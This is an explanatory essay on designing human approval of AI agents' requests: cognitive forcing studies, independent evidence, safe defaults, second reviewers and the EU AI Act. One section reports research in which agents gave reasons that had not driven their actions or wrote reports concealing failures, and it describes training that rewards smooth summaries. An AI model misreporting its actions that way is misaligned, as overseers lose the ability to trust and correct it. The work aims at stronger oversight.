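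In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times in four, and the study tested three ways of presenting it. In the first, people chose an ingredient before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the advice, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

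| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen its advice. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that judging first works better than the other two. People rated the system as more complex with forcing. Those who liked and trusted the AI most did worst when it was wrong.

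Forcing may also make people reject more good advice, a problem that the overall scores don't show and that matters more when the AI is rarely wrong. The table implies that when the AI was right, people were right on about 72 percent of meals with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing. That five-point gap could be chance. If it is real, and if an AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases instead of 25, forcing would prevent about four mistakes in every 1,000 cases and cause 49. It would then be worth using only if accepting the AI's error is at least 13 times as bad as rejecting its good advice. That is easy to believe for deleting a customer database, but not for choosing between two file names.

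Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to plans an AI makes before starting work, warns that too much friction can overload people and make them perform worse. Irritation should matter less at one request a month than at a hundred a day, though no experiment has compared the two.

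### Evidence that the agent did not write

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer bad requests when each request linked the agent's earlier steps and stated their combined effect. The researchers had made sure those statements were true, but a working agent writes its own account and may get the crucial fact wrong, as Grigorev's agent did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They propose checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of what it did.

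Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make careless approval more likely. They do not measure this loop, but it requires no bad intent from anyone.

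One remedy is to have separate software attach the evidence. For the old database, the approval tool could copy the list of recent connections straight from the server. The list should cover more than a month, so that it includes the last billing run. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A short list of connections meets that condition. A raw log of the whole seven-hour night would be equally independent of the agent, but it would take too much effort to check, and few people would read it.

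### Time, "I cannot tell" and what happens by default

Making people wait does little by itself. Chen and Howe report that neither forcing people to search longer nor asking them to confirm their answers reduced misses when the search was difficult. Yet the 30-second wait in the meal experiment worked about as well as the other forcing designs. The difference may be that those people were waiting for advice and could form their own view in the meantime, while the searchers already had all the information in front of them. A request should therefore leave plenty of time, but delaying the "approve" button is unlikely to help much unless the overseer can use the delay to find something out.

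An overseer asked at 5 a.m. cannot honestly answer some requests. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", the overseer has to guess, and the agent cannot distinguish the guess from knowledge. Angluin and colleagues studied this in theory, with programs that learn a rule by asking questions. They proved that any class of rules that can be learned efficiently when some answers are wrong can also be learned efficiently when those answers are "I don't know" instead. Whether the reverse holds is an open question.

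People do use an "I don't know" option. Godwin and Hout, in *Just Say 'I Don't Know'*, had students look for the letter "o" in clusters of overlapping letters. Students who could answer "I don't know" did so more often as the overlap increased, and very quickly on the most cluttered displays. This was reasonable, since much of what they saw was illegible. But an overseer who wants to go back to bed could use the same option to avoid the work. If overseers had to write a few words on what is missing, the option would be a less convenient way out, and the agent or the next person would know what to look for.

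The agent needs a default action for when the overseer doesn't reply or replies "I cannot tell." In an invented example, an old database costs $40 a month to keep, and deleting it would cost $100,000 if somebody turned out to need it. Keeping it for another year costs $480, so deleting it now makes sense only if the chance that somebody will need it is below 0.48 percent. Few overseers could be that sure in the middle of the night. The default should therefore be to keep the database, and the agent should never treat a request that times out as approved.

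Often the agent can also take a reversible step, which makes the overseer's accuracy less important. It could block access to the database but keep the data. If the billing program fails three days later, an engineer can restore access in minutes. Not every system has such a step. A car that stops in a fast lane is not safe, and the autopilot of flight 447 could not pause the aircraft while the pilots worked out what had happened.

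### The request rewritten

With these changes, the message to the engineer might read:

> **What should happen to the database customers_old?** The rest of the migration is finished, and nothing is waiting for this answer. We don't know whether any program needs this database. Nothing has connected since midnight, but that is weak evidence because the agent switched off the old web server then. The approval tool has copied these records from the server: all connections in the past 35 days, all scheduled jobs that mention this database, and the date of the last successful test of its backup. (1) Which program or team is most likely to need this database next? (The agent's recommendation appears after you answer.) (2) Which option do you choose: keep it; block access for 35 days and keep the data; delete it permanently; or cannot tell, because this is missing: ____? If nobody answers, the database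 stays. At 9 a.m. the request also goes to the billing team.

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect on how people respond to an AI's requests or advice. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from a different kind of task or from calculation, and "proposed" means there is only an argument.

| Change | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown fact comes first | Readers can mistake a gap for reassurance | Inferred |
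| The message connects the silence to the web server | Linked steps helped people spot bad requests | Tested |
| The approval tool supplies the records | The agent's account may be wrong | Proposed |
| Question 1 asks for the likeliest user | Rarity had no detectable effect on this kind of question | Inferred |
| The recommendation appears later | People copy bad advice less often | Tested, with mixed results |
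| A reversible option | A mistake costs less | Inferred |
| "Cannot tell", with a reason | The agent learns that the answer is not a guess | Inferred |
| The database stays if nobody answers | A sleeping overseer approves nothing | Inferred |

The new message takes several minutes to answer properly, so it suits an agent that asks once a month but not one that asks a hundred times in an afternoon. Nobody has tested the whole combination, and some parts could interfere with one another. For example, the reversible option might tempt people to skip the connection list.

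### One reader or two

An organisation can send a dangerous request to a second person, but studies conflict on whether this helps. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Chen and Howe attribute the failure to the two searchers tending to miss the same targets.

How much a second reader helps depends on why people err. Angluin and colleagues distinguish errors that vary when someone repeats a question from errors that persist. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer eventually corrects the first kind but not the second. Two engineers who each have a one-in-ten chance of not reading a request properly will seldom both fail on the same one, but if both wrongly believe that billing moved to another system last year, they will make the same mistake every time. A second reader should therefore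 help more if that person works in another team, looks at different records and doesn't see the first answer. This is an inference, since the search experiments gave both people the same picture.

The rule for combining the answers matters at least as much. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. The study recombined more than 41,000 existing human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The rule was right 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice in the usual way, and the second person was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

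For an overseer, however, this rule would check the wrong decisions. An agent's request to delete a database is in effect a vote for deletion, so a second person would see it only if the first refused. The second person could therefore overturn refusals but never catch a mistaken approval. The table applies three rules to overseers who each refuse 60 percent of bad requests and 4 percent of good ones, assuming that their errors are independent.

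| Rule | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 60% | 4% |
| The action needs approval from both people | 84% | 8% |
| A second person decides if the first disagrees with the agent | 36% | 0.2% |

Berger and colleagues' data show the same weakness. When the AI was wrong, their rule was right about 12 percentage points less often than people given ordinary advice. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. An organisation that wants to catch an agent's mistakes should require both approvals and accept more mistaken refusals. If the second person misses 80 percent of the bad requests that the first one missed, the pair refuses 68 percent of all bad requests instead of 84 percent, and that may not be enough to justify waking a second person.

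### Pooling requests from many machines

A company could send all requests to a shared desk, as Waymo does with its cars, instead of giving each team its own overseer. If ten teams each get a dozen requests a year, one person at the shared desk would get a request about every three days. By the invented formula for fading skill, that person would be right 94 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for someone who gets one a month. They would also see ten times as many of each unusual kind of request as a single team's overseer.

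The person at the desk would not know that one team's billing program runs on the first of the month. If some requests depend on such local knowledge, and the person at the desk can only guess at the answers, pooling loses its advantage once these requests make up about a fifth of the total. This assumes that a team's own overseer answers these requests as well as any others.

Dividing the work might keep both advantages. The desk would investigate the request and decide, but it would first ask the team that owns the database one factual question. The desk would need the authority to wait for the answer. No experiment has compared pooled and local overseers of AI agents, so the case for pooling is an inference from what researchers know about practice.

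### Whether to ask a person at all

Some developers would hand routine checks to automated reviewers. Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts gives them a strong argument, since the testers caught almost nothing that the classifier had missed. Human reviewers can also get bored after fifty harmless actions or want to finish the job and go home, problems that don't affect a classifier that judges each action separately.

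The argument is weaker for decisions that depend on what somebody wants, which Anthropic's classifier sometimes misjudged in real sessions. An automated reviewer may also miss the same problems as the agent, especially if both rely on similar models. People in the Serengeti experiment similarly struggled with the same pictures as the AI.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They recommend automated checks for anything that requires no judgment. They also propose that developers limit what an agent may do alone, group related actions so that a person can review them together, and ask questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at dangerous moments. They want employers to rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They also say that the person who approves an action should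 not benefit from it or have an output target to meet.

Mitchell and colleagues would also monitor the overseers. A reviewer's attention may be fading if their reviews get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They concede that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data for other purposes, and that people may learn to produce good figures without reviewing any better.

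They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a sequence of actions that the person has to keep track of, and that agents change too fast for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They agree that these help, but point out that people rarely engage closely with every detail, and that no interface alone can eliminate approval fatigue or make up for a mismatch between what the overseer can do and how the system works. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail someone.

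The replies are reasonable, but the paper tests none of its proposals, and part of its evidence that agents wear people down comes from users' own reports. Anthropic's figures also count against one likely use of the proposals, adding friction to ordinary permission prompts in the hope that people will start reading them. The two positions are compatible if machines handle the routine checks and people get only the requests that depend on their wishes, their authority or facts the agent cannot reach. Requests would then be even rarer, so an organisation that works this way would have a greater need for planted requests and practice.

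### What the law requires

In the European Union, organisations may not be free to leave people out of some uses of AI. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can get credit. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. An agent that moves a company's website would not usually count as high-risk.

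Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date that applies to an organisation depends on the outcome of that proposal. The Act does not specify how many bad requests a competent overseer should catch, or how recently they must have practised.
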